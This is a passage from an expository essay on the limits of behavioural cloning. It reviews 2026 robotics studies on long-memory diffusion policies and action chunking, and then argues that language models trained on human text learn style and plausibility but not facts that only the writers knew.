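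Between the two is what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. The expert is still outside the class, but it visits every state at least 1/C times as often as the learner does. If the clone errs at rate ε on the expert's states, its loss is at most the smaller of

CμHε and H²ε,

where μ is the recoverability parameter. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand, C = 10 and μ = 1, the first expression is 10 and the second is 1,000, which is everything the learner could lose.

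A learner with a simulator can do better in this regime without asking the expert anything. It runs its current policy to find which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the demonstrations from those states. This removes the factor C from the bound, leaving a loss of 1 in the example if the weights are exact. However, ε is now the error on the reweighted data, which can be up to C times the original error. The method therefore helps only if some policy in the class is accurate in the states the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate the benefit because cloning left no room for improvement on the benchmarks they used.

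Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong to the middle regime. A larger network can move such a task into the easy regime if the old network was too small, but not if the error comes from missing information, which they list as a possible cause.

### What a longer memory recovers

An image can show a robot an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction and its contact with other surfaces uncertain, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey. The robot can learn some of these properties by handling the object. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that notices an off-centre mass while lifting an object and needs to remember it for the next grasp. In one task in *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), the robot has to infer friction from several attempts.

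Researchers disagree about whether a policy can learn to use a long history. *BPP* reports that adding past observations often makes robot policies worse. It says that copying previous actions is only one reason, because a long history also contains many irrelevant patterns that happen to fit the recorded data. *Workspace Models* (2026) calls plain conditioning on the whole history infeasible with the amount of data robot projects usually have.

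In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found these verdicts too harsh. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies, networks that produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They varied the length of the history, the architecture and the number of demonstrations. Their standard number of demonstrations for each task was what a project on that task would typically have.

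In one of their tasks, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, and pushes the block back to where it started. Policies with a long memory did worse than those with a short one when trained on half the standard number of demonstrations, but better with the standard number or more. In a similar task where the robot grasps a brick, a long memory helped even with half the data.

When a policy with a long memory failed, the cause was usually poor pushing rather than forgetting. If it managed to return the block at all, it usually chose the right place, but pushing takes more data to learn when the input is longer. One common architecture failed badly with long histories, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the earlier pessimism. When data were scarce, training a single policy on histories of several lengths improved success by a factor of 1.25 to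 2, depending on the task.

They also succeeded on a task where *BPP* had reported that a policy given a plain long history fails. The robot must scoop marshmallows into a bowl exactly twice and then press a button. The bowl may already contain some, so the robot has to remember its own scoops. A policy that read 92 past observations learned the task from 100 demonstrations, although the two teams used different robots and surroundings.

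So the second premise holds for a good range of tasks, given enough data and a suitable network. But in all these tasks, the robot's own sensors had picked up what it needed to remember, either the block's starting place or the number of scoops. A longer memory does not give the robot facts that only the demonstrator knew.

### Why predicting several actions helps

Nearly all current robot policies use action chunking. They predict a sequence of actions, such as the next 20, from one observation and carry out some or all of them before using a new observation. This is odd if the latest observation contains everything the expert acted on, because the policy ignores newer observations while it carries out the sequence. One explanation is that chunking compensates for something the expert acted on that the observation doesn't contain.

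Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found a clear example in demonstrations of opening a drawer. The person stopped for several steps after reaching the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that receives only the latest image has no information about how long the pause has lasted, and it waits or moves at random. A policy that predicts a chunk of several actions at once can include the whole pause in one chunk.

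The same thing shows up more widely in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. An observation from ten steps earlier (half a second, at 20 steps a second) predicted the person's action better than the current one did. If the current observation held everything people were reacting to, an older one could not be more informative.

However, this explains only part of the benefit. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much older observations helped prediction and how much chunking raised the success rate. They also tested policies that choose a new action at every step from an old observation, with a delay that was either fixed or drawn at random at each step. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length or delay for each task.

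| Task | Latest observation, one action | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, so the policy did not need to commit to several actions at once. On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay fell short, but a random delay made up most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy works partly like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors tend to cancel, because it learns to predict each action from observations of many ages. Using several separately trained networks increased this effect and raised success on Transport from 12.6 to 41.5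 per cent. The pattern was the same on three tasks with a real robot arm, where a random delay matched or beat chunking.

Old observations can help even when the expert needs only the current one. The learner's errors build up as it acts, so an earlier observation is likely to be closer to the situations in the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for smooth, deterministic dynamics. With a prediction error of ε, the loss of a policy that uses the latest observation can grow as 2^H ε. A chunk or a delay of k steps reduces this to the order of

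(k + 1)^(H/k) ε,

provided the policy predicts accurately over the whole k steps. For 100 steps and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10^30 to 3 × 10^10. Neither figure is any use as a guarantee, but the comparison shows how chunking could help without any hidden state.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, make the same point with full observability from the start. They consider stable systems, where the effect of a small wrong action fades by itself. Even in such a system, a slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can make errors grow. They prove that long enough chunks prevent this, even when the expert reacts only to the current state. In a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate although the policy saw the full state, so chunking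 can help even without hidden state.

Their explanation has its own weak point, the assumption of stability. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested it on twelve simulated tasks by making one action slightly wrong and tracking the deviation while the robot carried out its remaining actions unchanged. In demonstrations of lifting an object, the deviation grew fast enough to at least double over 24 steps from 21 per cent of the states. It clearly shrank from none of them, and the remaining states fell in between. Measured over only the first 8 steps, the share with clear growth was 70 per cent. The share of clearly stable states did not exceed 7 per cent on any task. Letting the policy look again and replan rarely turned a growing error into a shrinking one.

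Goyal found that deviations typically grow at first and then level off. Zhang and colleagues' definition of stability allows some early growth but requires the deviation to fade afterwards, and 24 steps may be too few to show whether it does. The measurements are evidence against treating a robot's whole task as stable at one fixed rate, but they don't explain away the improvement on the tool-hanging task.

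*Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) gives the best evidence for hidden state, from a test on a real two-armed robot. The policy received either one image or a history of 32 steps, and predicted a chunk of either 8 or 32 actions. With a single image, the shorter chunk made the robot shaky and performance collapsed. With the history, the shorter chunk gave the best results, so the policy no longer needed to predict as far ahead.

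Chunking thus seems to help in at least two ways. It substitutes for missing history, and it limits the growth of errors that would occur even with full information. How much each matters depends on the task and the control rate. When robots made 50 to 60 decisions a second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so several consecutive recorded actions belong to one human decision, which the images do not show.

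The first column of the table matters most for the third premise. The plainest form of cloning, which chooses one action from the latest observation, succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials on Libero-10. Cloning works on robots, but mostly in versions that compensate for the failures the theory describes.

### Is the text so far the whole state?

Language models choose from a list of tokens, so they avoid the exponential growth of errors that continuous actions can cause. In the bracket task, the text so far is also a complete state, because the right way to close the brackets depends only on the brackets already there. But most writers also draw on things that are not in the text, such as their memories or what is on their desk.

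When one person writes without interruption, this hidden knowledge does not stop a model from matching the text. In the earlier formula for the expert's episodes, the hidden context c affected both the expert's choices and what happened next. Here, the only thing that happens next is that the chosen word joins the text, whatever the writer knows. The transition probabilities drop out, and the probability of a whole text is

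Σ_c p(c) ∏_t π*(a_t | h_t, c) = ∏_t p(a_t | h_t).

The right-hand side is a policy that depends only on the text so far. If the class contains this policy, the likelihood argument applies, and the distribution of the model's texts can come as close as we like to that of human texts.

But that covers only rewards that someone could compute from the text alone, which excludes truth. Suppose the record consists of meeting notices, each written by someone who knows the day, and that the five weekdays are equally common. The best possible model gives each day a probability of one fifth. As in the tail-light problem, its notices look exactly like the real ones, but for any actual meeting it names the wrong day four times out of five.

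Now suppose that one writer in ten does not know the day and says so. The model learns to copy this rate, so one in ten of its notices will also state that the day is unknown, even though the model never has the information needed to identify it. It will name the right day in 18 per cent of its notices and a wrong day in 72 per cent.

Larger models solve part of this problem. The date of a famous battle is the same in every document that mentions it, so a model with enough capacity and data can learn it as part of the policy. But the day of next week's meeting changes from one notice to the next, so a model cannot learn it from old notices, however many it trains on.

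The same reasoning applies when developers fine-tune a model on answers written by people. If the writers know facts that the model has not learned, the training data contains confident answers to questions the model cannot answer. The model can fit this data by sounding confident whether or not it knows the answer. The writers could demonstrate "I don't know" at the right moments only if they knew what the model knows. A person who writes good answers for human readers may therefore be a poor expert for the model to copy, for much the same reason that the best teacher in a simulator may be the wrong one for a robot with only a camera.

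Training on the outputs of a stronger model changes the expert but leaves both problems in place. A smaller model may be unable to represent the stronger one's policy, and small mismatches can add up over a long answer. If the stronger model looked something up before answering, but the training data contains only the answer, the smaller model learns to answer without looking anything up.

When something outside the model responds to what it writes, the text so far is no longer a complete state, even for matching the distribution of texts. Suppose a model learns from records of programmers typing commands. The programmers had seen which files were on their computers, so few of their commands fail because a file is missing. A model that guesses a file name will get that error much more often and, like the clone in the bandit, may keep treating its own guess as evidence that the file exists.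 Listing the files first would help, but programmers who already knew the names had no reason to demonstrate that step.

### Where the premises hold

All three premises hold best when a program demonstrates a task in a simulator and the learner gets the same inputs as the program. Researchers have run many of the reassuring experiments this way. For robots that copy people, larger models and longer memories help with what the robot's sensors recorded, given enough demonstrations, but not with what the person knew beforehand. The policy may also still need chunks or delays to keep its errors from growing. For text written alone, the premises hold for style and plausibility but fail for truth wherever the writer relied on facts that are in neither the text nor the rest of the training data.
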